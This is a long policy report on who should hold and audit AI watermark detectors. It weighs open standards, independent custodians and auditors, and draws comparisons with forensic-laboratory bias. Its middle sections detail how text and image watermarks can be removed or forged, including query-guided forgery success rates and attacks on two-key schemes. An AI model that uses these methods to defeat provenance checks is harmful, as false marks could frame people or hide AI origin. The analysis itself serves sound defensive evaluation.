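Studies that found little loss of quality already existed in August. People arguing online mostly ignored them, but a school or newspaper that wanted to know who was right could have found out.

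#### Open standards

People who favour open standards don't want any organisation to be able to decide who gets to check. Their main example is the C2PA format for signed metadata. OpenAI makes the practical case for open standards in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). Information about a picture's origin is useful only if it survives beyond the platform where the picture first appeared, so other companies' software has to be able to read it and pass it on.

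Srinivasan considers it an advantage if ordinary users can check content without trusting a third party, and also asks what happens to a detector when its developer goes out of business. Other companies' software would still be able to read signed metadata in old files, but secret-key watermarks would become unreadable if nobody had kept the key.

Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta, want to bring this openness to text watermarks. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, they point out that researchers have assumed that public detectors are dangerous without measuring the risk. People can already remove a text watermark by rephrasing the text, without a detector. Milis and colleagues propose splitting the watermark between two keys. The developer would publish one, so any platform could build a detector into its software, and keep the other for investigating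 suspected tampering. They expect the need for public detection to grow as people let AI agents write messages for them, since recipients may want to check what they receive.

A more ambitious approach is a text watermark that works like a digital signature, so that anyone can test for it but only the developer can create a valid mark. *DHMark* (2026) calls this public verifiability and distinguishes it from public detection, which requires only that anyone can run the test. Public verifiability would remove the main objection to open detectors, which is forgery. But according to Milis and colleagues, no scheme of this kind is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once.

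#### Legal protection for outside researchers

Outsiders sometimes notice what a developer has missed or not mentioned. In 2025, people found invisible characters in ChatGPT's output by looking closely at the text, and OpenAI explained them as a by-product of training. Testing a model's safeguards is riskier, because it often means asking for things that the developer's terms of service forbid. A researcher who does so may lose their account or receive a letter from the company's lawyers.

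In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (March 2024), Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues asked developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers who test systems in good faith and disclose flaws responsibly, and not to suspend their accounts. The second promise matters because a suspension can end a project without anyone going to court. It is also harder to keep, because developers have to distinguish researchers who ask for dangerous instructions from criminals who do the same. The paper proposed letting trusted outsiders, such as universities, help decide who qualifies.

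Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, suggests similar protection for professional auditors. In *The Launch of AVERI*, he mentions legal safe harbours for those who "find things that companies don't want to hear about".

Such protection would also be useful to researchers who test watermark detectors. The EU Code lets researchers query the detectors, but a researcher who publishes an embarrassing error rate might reasonably worry about being refused access next time. Legal protection would not, however, help a researcher who never had access to the evidence.

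### Independent custodians should hold them

Custody appeals to people who share both the developers' concern about attackers and the critics' distrust of developers. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, accept that full public access to a detector would help people remove or forge marks, but they don't trust developers to judge their own marks. A company improves its reputation by announcing a watermark, even if the watermark works poorly. Making it robust costs money, and the first company to do so may lose users to competitors that mark nothing. OpenAI's internal survey suggests that companies consider the risk of losing users.

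They propose that independent bodies test detectors without seeing the keys. The tester would submit content of known origin and record the results, while the developer limited the number of queries or supplied the detector in a sealed software package. The developer could also publish a short code computed from the detector's settings. If the settings later changed, the code would no longer match, and the tester would know that the detector in use was not the certified one. The results would go into a public register.

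Some claims need an inspector who can see confidential records. The best example is Anthropic's assurance that nobody can trace Claude's watermark to a particular person. A developer that secretly gave every customer a different key could identify the source of a text by trying the keys until one matched. The text would contain nothing unusual, and Nemecek and colleagues argue that no outside test could distinguish this arrangement from a single shared key. Samples of Claude's text can't settle the question either way, so someone the public trusts has to inspect how Anthropic creates and assigns its keys.

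*Watermarking Should Be Treated as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) gives a further reason for inspecting keys, which is that how a developer assigns them can affect users' privacy even if they never leak. In an experiment the paper describes, an observer had neither the keys nor a detector, only up to 4,000 labelled texts from each of 16 sources. The observer attributed new texts to the right source 73% of the time, against about 6% for guessing. The experiment used a different kind of watermark from Claude's, so the figure may not carry over.

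The case for behaviour claims rests on the same need for a trusted reader. Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits. He told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that nobody forces AI companies to work with outside experts and that the companies "kind of write their own rules". He drew a comparison with vacuum cleaners, whose buyers don't test the battery for fire risk or take the manufacturer's word for it, because an independent laboratory has already tested it.

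#### Who the custodian could be

*Watermarking across Modalities* argues that "trusted, unbiased entities" would make watermark detection more trustworthy, but doesn't say who they should be. There are at least four kinds of candidate.

| Kind of body | Example | Main advantage | Main worry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public agency | The EU's AI Office | Can demand evidence by law | May be slow or short of specialists |
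| Private auditor | An accounting, testing or security firm | Can hire quickly as demand grows | The company it checks may be paying it |
| Non-profit body | A research institute or university | Has no shareholders to satisfy | Depends on donors or grants |
| Industry consortium | C2PA | Understands the technology and can agree common formats | Its members may be the companies it checks |

Public agencies have the strongest powers, but AI systems change faster than most agencies do. Nemecek and colleagues would make the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) the official certifier of watermarks, but have a consortium maintain the tests because NIST updates its work too slowly. Public agencies also raise a privacy problem, because some people who would trust a government to measure error rates would not want it to run a detector over what they write.

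Existing accounting, assurance and testing firms could move into AI auditing, or new companies could form to do it. Brundage sees a risk that these firms would produce large numbers of poor audits to meet deadlines and make a profit. He suggests a body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American non-profit set up after the Enron scandal to inspect financial auditors. The new body would pay better than the government to attract AI specialists, but it would answer to the public and could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation.

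Non-profits need funding too. By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years. Its backers included an AI insurance company, which has a commercial interest in audits, and current and former employees of AI developers. No single donor provided most of the money. Companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered it free use of their models. None of this is improper, and AVERI is open about it, but it shows how hard it is to find people who know the field and have no connection with the companies in it. AVERI plans to develop standards and pilot projects, and does not plan to become a large auditing firm.

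A consortium is the least independent of the four if developers control it. That matters less for C2PA's signatures, which anyone can check, but if members jointly held each other's watermark keys, the public would have to trust them much more.

People who call for independent oversight may mean either an inspector or a custodian. An inspector might visit once a year to check the keys and test records, but would leave them with the developer. A custodian would hold the detector or the key permanently and answer queries from the public. Most of the proposals above are for inspectors. Inspection would be enough to confirm that a developer uses one key for everybody, but it would not help a newspaper that the developer had barred from using its detector.

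### How holders combine the answers

Most of the organisations and researchers above give different answers for different tools, or for different parts of the same tool.

| Who | What they would open to anyone | What they would leave with the developer | Role for outsiders with special access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Checks of signed metadata in files | The text watermark's key and detector | Approved organisations may query the text detector |
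| OpenAI | Checks of images and audio | The text detector | Approved researchers and expert organisations may query it |
| Google | Checks of images, video and audio; the text watermark's published code | The keys to its own marks | GetReal Security, a content verification company, is a detection partner |
| Milis and colleagues | A detector using one of two keys | The other key | None proposed |
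| Nemecek and colleagues | Matched samples, a scoring method and settings | The key | Accredited auditors inspect how the developer manages keys |
| Brundage | Not the main concern | The model and internal records | Auditors examine them under secure conditions |

The need for a secret explains much of the pattern, since checking a text watermark requires one and checking signed metadata doesn't. But secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Google's image watermark also depends on a secret, and Google lets the public check images for it. Image watermarks are more reliable than text watermarks, so a public image detector should mislead fewer people. If that explains the difference, the case for keeping text detectors closed should weaken as they become more reliable.

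OpenAI plans to release textGrain's technology as open source while restricting access to its own detector. Google similarly published the method behind SynthID-Text but not Gemini's key. Under this approach, outsiders can study a method closely and still know little about the version in use. Meta's researchers have proposed a partly public text detector, but according to *From Forensics to Ecosystems*, the company labels AI content on its platforms without offering the public a detector like Google's.

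### Five disputed questions

The disagreements that remain are mostly about facts, and evidence could change a reasonable person's mind on each of them.

1. **Security.** How much easier does a detector make it to remove or forge a mark? If the answer is "not much", developers lose their best argument for secrecy. If it is "a great deal", opening a detector to everyone could make its results worthless, including to the people who wanted it opened.
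2. **Bias.** Do people reach kinder conclusions when they check their own work? Developers have an obvious interest in good results, but so does an auditor who hopes the same client will hire them again. Moving the tools to an outsider helps only if the outsider is less biased in practice.
3. **The right to challenge.** Can someone fairly contest a result from a tool that they are not allowed to examine? Nemecek and colleagues want a way to dispute a finding that does not run through the developer alone. A confidential examination by an independent expert might be enough, or the accused person might need to test the tool themselves.
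4. **Access to evidence on behaviour.** How much can outsiders learn about an AI system from the version on sale, and which claims can they check only with internal records or deeper access to the model? The answer determines whether legal protection for researchers would be enough, or whether developers would also have to open their files.
5. **Competence of outside checkers.** Are there enough people outside the developers who can do this work well, and does accreditation identify them? According to Kahn, the few people with the right mix of skills often get lucrative offers from the companies they would be auditing. An independent checker who misses serious faults could leave the public worse off than having no checker at all, because people would stop looking.

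## Does giving outsiders a detector make marks easier to remove or forge?

Developers fear that giving outsiders a detector would help people remove or forge watermarks. Forgery does more harm to anyone who relies on the results, because it produces a false positive that could discredit a developer or get a student punished. The false negative from a removed mark matters less because a negative result is already weak evidence.

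A detector is bound to help attackers a little. Keeping it secret is justified only if it would help them much more than the methods they already have. That depends on whether the developer offers the detection key, a detector that people can download, a query service that returns scores, or one that answers only yes or no.

### What attackers can do without a detector

Text watermarks are already easy to remove. Milis and colleagues generated answers of about 360 tokens to 1,000 questions, using four watermarks, and had a small language model reword them without feedback from a detector. This removed the mark from 70% to 95% of the answers, depending on the watermark. In a much smaller test, Nemecek and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o paraphrase and summarise each of five texts marked with SynthID-Text. The detector barely recognised four of the five originals and recognised none of the ten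 altered versions. As mentioned above, OpenAI's textGrain is also fragile.

Forging a mark without a detector is much harder. In the experiment by Milis and colleagues, attempts succeeded at most 0.4% of the time, with a detector set to wrongly flag 0.1% of unmarked texts. Attackers can do better by changing a few words in a marked text to reverse its meaning, which leaves most of the mark in place, or by collecting a lot of marked output and trying to infer the pattern. The second method worked on most texts when the watermark's seed depended on the two preceding tokens, but on at most 3% when it depended on three. The published version of SynthID-Text uses four.

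Forgery is mainly useful for marking content that the developer's model would refuse to write. Someone who wants a mark on a harmless text can ask Claude to translate it, and Claude will mark every word of the translation.

### What each grade of access adds

Milis and colleagues then gave the attackers a detector. Two of their four watermarks were versions of Aaronson's scheme, which SynthID-Text builds on. The other two used a "green list". At each step, the key selects a random quarter of the vocabulary, and the software makes those tokens somewhat more likely. The table gives the range of success rates across the four watermarks.

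| What the attacker has | Removal by rewording | Removal by changing up to 10% of words | Forgery by rewording | Forgery by changing up to 10% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 70–95% | 2–34% | 0–0.4% | 0.1–0.2% |
| Yes/no answers | 81–99% | 2–40% | 0.3–1.1% | 0.1–0.5% |
| A score for every token | 99.5–100% | 16–99% | 6–79% | 1–56% |

#### The key

Anyone with the key to a text watermark can forge it at will. They can also remove it almost every time, but that matters less because rewording the text already works well without the key.

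If a key leaks, the developer can switch to a new one, but a positive result for the old key proves little unless other evidence shows that the text existed before the leak. Image watermarks have a similar problem. According to *SynthID-Image*, Google can update its detector at any time, but the detector must still recognise marks already in circulation, so any weakness in an older marking method remains in the images marked with it.

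#### A downloadable detector

A downloadable detector for a watermark like SynthID-Text has to contain the key, and a skilled user could probably extract it, so giving people the software is nearly the same as giving them the key.

Google's image watermark works differently. One neural network adds the mark and another detects it, so a copy of the detector doesn't directly give anyone the means to mark images. Google still considers it dangerous to release. A threat model is a description of what attackers want, what they know and what they can do, and the one in *SynthID-Image* lists five aims:

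- removing the mark
- forging it
- copying the networks
- extracting secret keys
- altering the payload, a short hidden message that can, for example, identify which company's system made the image.

An attacker who can inspect the detector's network is in a much stronger position than one who sees only its answers. Attackers also benefit from having the same image with and without the mark, many queries and a lot of computing power. Google's main goal was to resist attackers with limited information. If the detector were open, removal would be "particularly easy", so forgery would become the main concern. Attackers could also practise on an open version and use what they learned against Google's closed one.

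Apple had this kind of trouble in 2021 with NeuralHash, a neural network that recognises known images of child sexual abuse rather than watermarks. Apple put it on users' devices, where anyone could study it. Attacks that made it confuse unrelated images soon appeared, as Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues recount in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025).

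The published results for Google's watermark don't show how much its secrecy helps. The team altered 10,000 photographs in 30 everyday ways, such as cropping, compressing, filtering and adding text. With the false positive rate again at 0.1%, SynthID-O found 99.98% of marked images when the strength of each change varied at random. It found 98% even when the team combined several changes at their most severe, against 56% for the next best method. So the watermark survives ordinary editing well, but the team didn't test it against an attacker who deliberately searches for the rare changes that break it.

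Google's paper also describes a defence against forgery that would work even if attackers had the detector. The developer stores a compact fingerprint of every image it generates, and accepts an image as its own only if it has the mark and matches a stored fingerprint. But the developer then has to keep records of what its users make, and chance matches become more common as the database grows.

#### A query service that returns scores

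Milis and colleagues found that giving out a score is little safer than giving out a key. An attacker who compares the scores of nearly identical texts can work out roughly how much each word contributes, so one overall score per text is about as useful to them as a score for every token.

In *VOW*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a forger could imitate a watermark with exact feedback from its detector. They had a language model write texts without the key, but let it learn from the detector whether each candidate word counted towards the mark. The model wrote 1,000 texts for each of three green-list watermarks, and the detectors were set to a nominal false positive rate of one in 100,000. The detectors accepted all 1,000 forgeries for two of the watermarks and 902 for the third. The researchers compared quality for only one watermark, and its forgeries read almost as naturally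 as genuinely marked text.

Each forgery took roughly 450 to 530 queries, or more than three weeks at twenty queries a day. Limits on use would therefore slow a forger down a lot, but a patient one could get around them with several accounts.

These results count against the proposal in *Watermarks Without Verification*, discussed in the previous section, for a detector that reports a score. A score would give honest users more information than a verdict alone, but it would also let forgery succeed most of the time instead of only by luck. Developers could still give scores to testers whose identity they know.

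#### A query service that answers yes or no

A detector's yes/no answers were almost no help to forgers, but they modestly helped people who wanted to remove a mark, raising the success rate of rewording by 4 to 11 percentage points. These attackers also changed the text slightly less, since they could stop as soon as the detector no longer found the mark.

A forger with unlimited queries could still succeed by chance. If the false positive rate is 0.1%, the detector wrongly flags about one unmarked text in 1,000 as marked, so a forger who kept submitting different versions would need about 1,000 tries on average. At twenty queries a day, that would take 50 days, or almost 14 years if the false positive rate were one in 100,000. A low false positive rate therefore protects against forgers as well as honest mistakes, although the detector then misses more short texts. The organisations that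 get unlimited queries under the EU Code could make 1,000 tries in an afternoon, but they are also the easiest users to identify.

Milis and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a further defence in which the detector answers at random when a score falls close to the threshold. Attackers would find the threshold harder to locate, but some honest users with borderline texts would get a meaningless answer.

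All of this evidence is about text. Luan and colleagues point out that researchers studying older kinds of watermark showed long ago that repeated yes/no answers can leak information about the secret pattern. Limits on queries may therefore matter more for images. Google's public site limits queries, but it also reports which segments of a video or audio file carry the mark, which gives more feedback than a yes or no.

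### Marks that anyone could check

Signed metadata largely avoid the problem because making a signature and checking it take different keys, so even a million queries to the checking software wouldn't help a forger. The software doesn't help with removal either, since a screenshot already removes the metadata. Several groups of researchers have tried to use different keys for making and checking a mark inside the content, where a screenshot or a copy and paste would not remove it.

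#### Digital signatures inside the content

Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, hide a digital signature in the text itself. In simplified form, the method goes like this:

1. The model writes an opening block of text, and the software signs it with the developer's private key.
2. The model continues in short blocks, each of which stands for one bit of the signature. If a block stands for the wrong bit, the model tries again.
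3. Anyone with the public key can read the bits back out of the text and check the signature.

The drawback is that the scheme needs long passages. If each block has ℓ tokens and the signature has s bits, a complete mark takes ℓ(1 + s) tokens, one block for the opening and one for each bit. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) guarantees a complete mark in an unaltered passage of at least twice that length, or 2ℓ(1 + s) tokens.

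Luan and colleagues tested an implementation that needs about 1,000 tokens per signature. It recognised 97.4% of texts of that length, but replacing some of the words with synonyms destroyed the signature. With the watermark, the small model they used solved about 1% of a set of maths problems, down from 81% without it. Fairoze and colleagues proved that their method doesn't distort the text, but the proof assumes that every block is highly unpredictable, and the answer to a maths problem is not. Luan's group was also testing a rival to its own design, so another implementation might do better.

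Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe a scheme for images in which the developer signs a numerical summary of what the picture looks like, then hides the summary and signature in the picture with an ordinary watermark. Anyone can check the picture by extracting both, verifying the signature and confirming that the summary still fits. The researchers proved that the scheme would be robust, public and unforgeable with good enough components, but they also showed that the components were not good enough.

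One difficulty is space. Common types of signature take up at least 384 bits, not counting the summary, but SynthID-O's payload holds 136 bits and another leading watermark held 200 at most. The researchers expected engineers to solve this, for example by storing the data elsewhere and putting only a reference to it in the watermark. The summary is a bigger difficulty. One of the best networks for recognising altered copies of a picture scored 0.986, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, but its score fell to 0.057, or nearly always wrong, after the researchers made barely visible changes designed to fool it. A forger could use such changes to attach a genuine signature to a different picture.

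The networks tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the better ones resisted attack somewhat more, so the obstacle may shrink. For text, even a perfect signature would leave some doubt about the rest of the document. *DHMark* claims only that a text contains evidence its issuer authorised, not that the issuer's system produced the whole document.

#### Pseudorandom codes

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so the receiver can recover it after some damage. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) constructs codes that also look random to anyone without the key. A language model can mark its text by using such a code in place of its usual random choices. Without the key, nobody can feasibly tell marked text from unmarked text, however much of it they collect, so forgers should not be able to infer the pattern from a developer's output. The mark survives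 cropping and the random replacement or deletion of a fixed share of the tokens.

Reading a mark made with a pseudorandom code still requires a secret key, so these codes don't make detection public, but they might make a query service safer. To do that, they need to survive damage chosen by an attacker who has seen the detector's answers, which is harder than surviving random damage. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that a watermark can do this only if the underlying code withstands attackers who can query its decoder. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) applies the approach to images, for attackers who submit their queries in batches. Researchers have tried pseudorandom codes on image generators, but the work is still experimental.

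#### Proofs that the detector ran correctly

A developer could also keep the key secret but let outsiders confirm that it used the key honestly. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning the secret behind it. In *PVMark* (Duan, Xiang and Zhang, 2025), the developer first publishes a code that commits it to one key. When the developer later checks a text, it supplies a proof that the detector used that key and added up the scores correctly. The developer therefore can't disown a harmful text by running the detector with the wrong key.

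For SynthID-Text, the prototype took about half a minute to prepare a proof for 200 tokens and about three minutes for 2,000. Verifying a proof took less than two seconds. The proofs need no extra text, and Duan and colleagues report that detection and robustness were almost unchanged. But the developer has to build the watermark with different hash functions from the start, so the method would not work on text that Gemini or Claude has already marked.

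The proof also discloses the score, so a developer that supplied proofs to everyone on request would in effect be running a public scoring service, with the same risk of forgery. A proof that revealed only whether the score passed the threshold should be possible and would be safer.

The design by Luan and colleagues also protects the user. The user's software disguises each piece of the text before sending it to the developer's server, which applies the key and proves that it did so correctly. The user's software then works out the result. The developer never sees the text, which would suit a publisher with a confidential manuscript, and the user gets a record that a third party can verify later. The detector recognised 99.4% of marked 200-token texts and wrongly flagged six in a million unmarked ones. The design's drawbacks include some loss of writing quality and a data transfer 13.5 times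 the size of the text.

This is the same system whose exact feedback made forgery so easy. It also hides users' queries from the server, so the developer can't notice a forger at work. Luan's group designed it for organisations that want to examine their own documents, and it suits them, but it would be a poor choice for an anonymous public service.

#### A public mark and a private mark

The two-key design from Milis and colleagues comes closest to something a developer could use now. The software chooses each token using one of the two keys, picked at random. The public detector looks for one key's mark, and the developer's detector looks for both.

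An attacker guided by the public detector changes the public mark more than the private one, and the developer can test for the difference. If S₁ is the text's score under the public key and S₂ its score under the private key, then

T = S₁ − S₂

should be close to zero for any text that nobody has tampered with, marked or not. A large positive T suggests forgery and a large negative T suggests removal. To decide what counts as large, the developer's software randomly swaps the two keys' scores at each token, repeats this 50,000 times, and counts how often chance alone produces a gap that big.

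The test caught most forgeries by attackers who didn't know about it, but attackers who did know could hold back to keep the gap small. When they edited individual words using exact scores from the public detector, they fooled that detector more than 99% of the time. Up to 45% of their forgeries also got past the developer's two tests, which would leave many false accusations uncorrected. The attackers needed exact scores to do this, but anyone with the public key can compute them, and other platforms would need that key to build the detector into their own software. It would be safer for a developer to keep both keys and offer yes/no answers based on one of them, but people would again depend on its service.

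In a dispute, only the holder of the private key can tell whether somebody forged the public mark. The public mark uses only about half the tokens, so it is weaker than an undivided mark and its detector needs longer texts. The method has also worked with a version of SynthID-Text, but so far only in research.

| Design | Who can check | Main cost | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata | Anyone | Easily lost | Widely deployed |
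| Signature inside text | Anyone | About 1,000 nearly unaltered tokens; poor writing in one test | Research |
| Signature inside an image | Anyone | Existing image-recognition networks are too easy to fool | Theory, with tests of components |
| Pseudorandom codes | Whoever holds the key | Detection stays private | Experiments |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The key holder runs the check and anyone can verify it | Up to three minutes per proof; discloses the score | Prototype |
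| Disguised queries (VOW) | Anyone the developer's server answers | Exact feedback helps forgers | Prototype |
| Public and private marks | Anyone, for the public mark | Weaker public mark; some forgeries escape both tests | Research |

### What a developer can refuse on security grounds

A developer has a strong case for refusing to publish a text watermark's key, or a downloadable detector that contains it, because forgery would become trivial and the developer could not undo the release. There is also a good case against releasing a downloadable image detector, though it rests more on past attacks on neural networks in general than on published tests of SynthID.

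Exact scores are too dangerous to give out through an anonymous public service, at least with the watermarks tested so far. The evidence doesn't justify withholding them from known testers, such as universities or accredited laboratories, that need them to examine near misses. A tester could misuse the scores, but the developer would know who had them and could set conditions.

Security is a weak reason to refuse the public yes/no answers about whether text is watermarked. With sensible limits on queries, forgers gain almost nothing, and people removing marks, who already succeed most of the time, gain a little. This conclusion depends heavily on one study of fairly small models, and Anthropic or OpenAI could test it on their own watermarks. OpenAI and the EU Code instead justify restricting text detectors by their limited accuracy.

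## Does checking one's own work bias the result? Evidence from forensic laboratories and paid auditors

A developer may have good security reasons to keep its detection key, but somebody else could still measure the detector's error rate. Whether that is worth arranging depends on how much people's interests affect what they find when they check their own work. There is little direct evidence about AI developers, but forensic laboratories and pollution auditors have a longer record, and researchers have run experiments on both kinds of work.

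### Why the National Academy wanted laboratories out of police hands

Most public crime laboratories in the United States belong to a police department or another law enforcement agency, and their directors report to the head of that agency. At Congress's request, a National Academy of Sciences committee of scientists, lawyers and forensic practitioners studied the field and published *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* in 2009. One of the report's 13 recommendations was that Congress should pay states and cities to remove all public forensic laboratories from the administrative control of police and prosecutors.

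Some of the committee's reasons concerned money and priorities. A laboratory inside a police department competes with other units for its budget, and its director has less say over which cases come first. Other reasons concerned judgement. Analysts often work towards an answer that a particular case needs, and they sometimes face pressure to sacrifice sound methods for speed. The committee thought that anyone employed by police or prosecutors ran a general risk of bias, which they usually wouldn't notice.

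An analyst can do every test correctly and still mislead a court by choosing which results to report. In North Carolina, the state laboratory reported signs of blood on Greg Taylor's truck but left out follow-up tests that came back negative. Taylor spent 17 years in prison for murder before his lawyers found those results and judges exonerated him in 2010. Chris Swecker, a former assistant director of the FBI, then audited the laboratory and found more than 200 cases in which its reports on blood tests heavily favoured the prosecution, according to KCUR (2012).

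The committee had much less evidence about how common such bias was. It cited experiments in which fingerprint examiners changed their minds about the same print after hearing a different story about the case. But it said that forensic scientists had done too little to address bias for anyone to judge the size of the problem. Nobody had compared the error rates of police laboratories with those of independent ones, so the committee based its recommendation on known scandals and reasoning about incentives.

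The committee applied the same reasoning to whoever would oversee the laboratories. It wanted a new federal agency, the National Institute of Forensic Science, to set standards and distribute funding. It ruled out the Department of Justice because the needs of law enforcement could conflict with those of science. It also decided against NIST, the standards institute that Nemecek and colleagues would like to see certify watermarks, partly because NIST had few ties to working forensic scientists.

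### How far the separation went

Congress never created the institute, so the money to move laboratories never came. In 2022 the forensic scientist Michael Kusluski wrote in *An easy win for criminal justice reform*, published in The Hill, that most laboratories were still under law enforcement control. The state laboratories in Virginia and Alabama had been independent for decades, and several cities had since separated theirs, often only after a scandal or a budget crisis. Kusluski explains that police rarely volunteer to give up their laboratories because an agency that pays for its own can put its own cases first instead of waiting its turn elsewhere.

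Some proposals would give prosecutors more control over forensic laboratories. Route Fifty's *Forensic crime labs are buckling as new technology increases demand* (2025) describes a Rhode Island bill to put the state laboratory under the attorney general, which legislators set aside for further study. Chicago Appleseed's *The Results Are In* objects to prosecutors' control of forensic laboratories in Cook County, Illinois. In England, The Justice Gap's *Why is the government ignoring evidence-based reports warning against police control* reports that the forensic scientist Angela Gallop has warned ministers against placing forensic science further under police control.

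American laboratories did more about the committee's other proposals. *Publicly Funded Forensic Crime Laboratories, 2020* (Brooks, 2023), a report for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, found that about 90% of them had accreditation in at least one type of work by 2020. Some 98% gave their analysts declared tests, in which the analyst knows that the sample is a test. Only 11% used blind tests, in which the analyst thinks the sample is real evidence, and among state laboratories the figure was 2%.

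People may take more care when they know they are being tested. In a 1977 national study, laboratories received both blind tests and tests they knew about, and they made more errors on the blind ones, including both missed findings and false ones.

### Houston's laboratory

The best-known case of separation followed serious failures at the Houston Police Department's laboratory. In late 2002 a local television station questioned the laboratory's DNA work. Outside auditors then found poorly trained staff, inadequate records and a roof that leaked onto evidence, and the police closed the DNA section. Its work had helped convict Josiah Sutton, whom police had arrested for rape at 16. A new DNA test cleared him in 2003, after more than four years in custody. That March, the New York Times asked in a headline whether Houston had the worst crime laboratory in the country.

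In 2005 the city hired Michael Bromwich, a former inspector general of the Department of Justice, to investigate. His team reviewed about 3,500 cases and issued its final report in June 2007. The team found major problems in 43 DNA cases and 50 cases involving older methods of blood typing. In four drug cases, analysts had reported results for tests they had never done. Bromwich blamed years of inadequate funding, weak management, poor training and missing quality control, as well as the conduct of individual analysts. Much of what he blamed had little to do with a wish to help the prosecution.

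Houston eventually moved the laboratory out of the police department. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a non-profit local government corporation created by the city, took over in April 2014, according to the centre's press release (2015). The centre is independent of the police but not of the city government. The mayor appoints its board of directors, the city council confirms them, and the city still provides most of its money. The police still send it most of its work.

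#### Blind tests in ordinary casework

In September 2015 the centre began slipping fake cases in among the real ones. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019), written by people who ran the programme, describes the method. A quality team separate from the analysts invents a suspect using a fake-name website, picks a street address from an online map and obtains a genuine police case number. It then prepares evidence for which it knows the correct result, such as blood with a measured amount of alcohol or a tool handled by a member of staff. Several police officers let the team submit requests in their names, so the analyst sees a real officer's name on the file.

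Making the fake evidence convincing was difficult. Analysts spotted some fakes because the handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer, so the team began writing with their non-dominant hands. One analyst noticed fingerprints on a crowbar in places where nobody would hold it. The centre gives analysts a coffee-shop gift card for correctly identifying a fake and charges them a dollar for a wrong guess. It uses what it learns to improve the next batch.

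Supplies for the blind tests cost about $30,000 in 2018, nearly all of it for blood samples. The centre paid a similar amount, $28,000, for ordinary declared tests. Staff time is the larger burden, and Hundl and colleagues think a laboratory needs at least two people working full time on such a programme. By 2018 the centre was aiming for blind tests to make up 5% of each section's casework.

#### What the results show

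By the end of 2018 the team had submitted 973 blind samples, and analysts had completed 901, all of which Hundl and colleagues counted as satisfactory. Forty of these were second opinions on firearms evidence, which the examiners knew about in advance. The table below breaks down the rest. Its last column gives the highest error rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with finding no errors in the samples that analysts did not recognise as tests, using the same reasoning as the 3,000-text calculation earlier in this report.

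| Type of work | Tests completed | Tests spotted | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicology (mostly alcohol in blood) | 381 | 13 | 0.8% |
| Seized drugs | 284 | 31 | 1.2% |
| Comparing fingerprints | 107 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Finding fingerprints on objects | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Firearms | 25 | 3 | 13% |
| DNA and body fluids | 16 | 0 | 17% |
| Phones, audio and video | 14 | 0 | 19% |

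The record is impressive for blood alcohol. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes a good mix of cases, including 89 samples without alcohol. But the 16 DNA tests are far too few to show that errors are rare in the work that had disgraced the old laboratory.

The centre's own staff also made the samples, decided what counted as satisfactory and reviewed the results. In one test, an analyst captured only parts of the text messages on a phone. In another, a supervisor and an analyst both overlooked a request to look for fingerprints and went ahead with a drug analysis that ruined the chance of finding any. The centre changed its procedures after both incidents but still classed the cases as satisfactory. An outside reviewer might well have counted at least the second as a failure. Hundl and colleagues deserve credit for describing the incidents,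 which can't be seen from the headline figure alone.

The definition of an error matters even more for firearms. Examiners compare the marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun, and may answer "inconclusive". *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reported 51 blind cases with 570 separate judgements and no unsatisfactory results. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in about 40% of the comparisons that had a definite right answer. That may have been prudent if the marks were poor, but the absence of errors doesn't show that examiners were usually right. The same applies to an AI detector that declines to give a verdict on difficult texts.

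Normally the second firearms examiner can read the first one's notes. When the centre hid the notes, the two examiners initially disagreed on at least one point in 8 of 40 cases, although they settled every disagreement by discussion.

#### What independence can take credit for

*Science, evidence, law, and justice* (2023) presents the Houston centre as an example to follow. The centre did recover, but it is much harder to say how much of that recovery came from separating from the police.

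The old laboratory had no similar programme of blind tests, so there is no earlier error rate to compare with the new centre's. It had also gained accreditation and changed its managers before the transfer. The new centre then added a new board, a separate quality team and, in 2017, a computer system that could hide test cases from analysts. Any of these changes might have improved the work without a change of ownership. A police laboratory could also run blind tests if its chief were willing to let a quality team report errors that might embarrass the department.

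Independence probably contributed to that willingness. But the programme also needed cooperation from the police, who gave the centre access to their records and supplied drugs and guns they were about to destroy. An independent laboratory on bad terms with its police force would have struggled to make a convincing fake.

### Three experiments on bias

Houston changed too many things at once for anyone to isolate the effect of an employer's interests. Three studies come closer, and each examines a different way those interests can influence the person doing the checking.

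#### What the analyst knows about the case

In *Subjectivity and Bias in Forensic DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2011), Itiel Dror and Greg Hampikian studied the DNA evidence from a gang rape in Georgia. The sample contained DNA from several people, which makes it hard to tell who contributed. The original analysts knew that one suspect had agreed to testify against the others and that the prosecution needed evidence to support him. They concluded that they could not exclude a particular man as a contributor.

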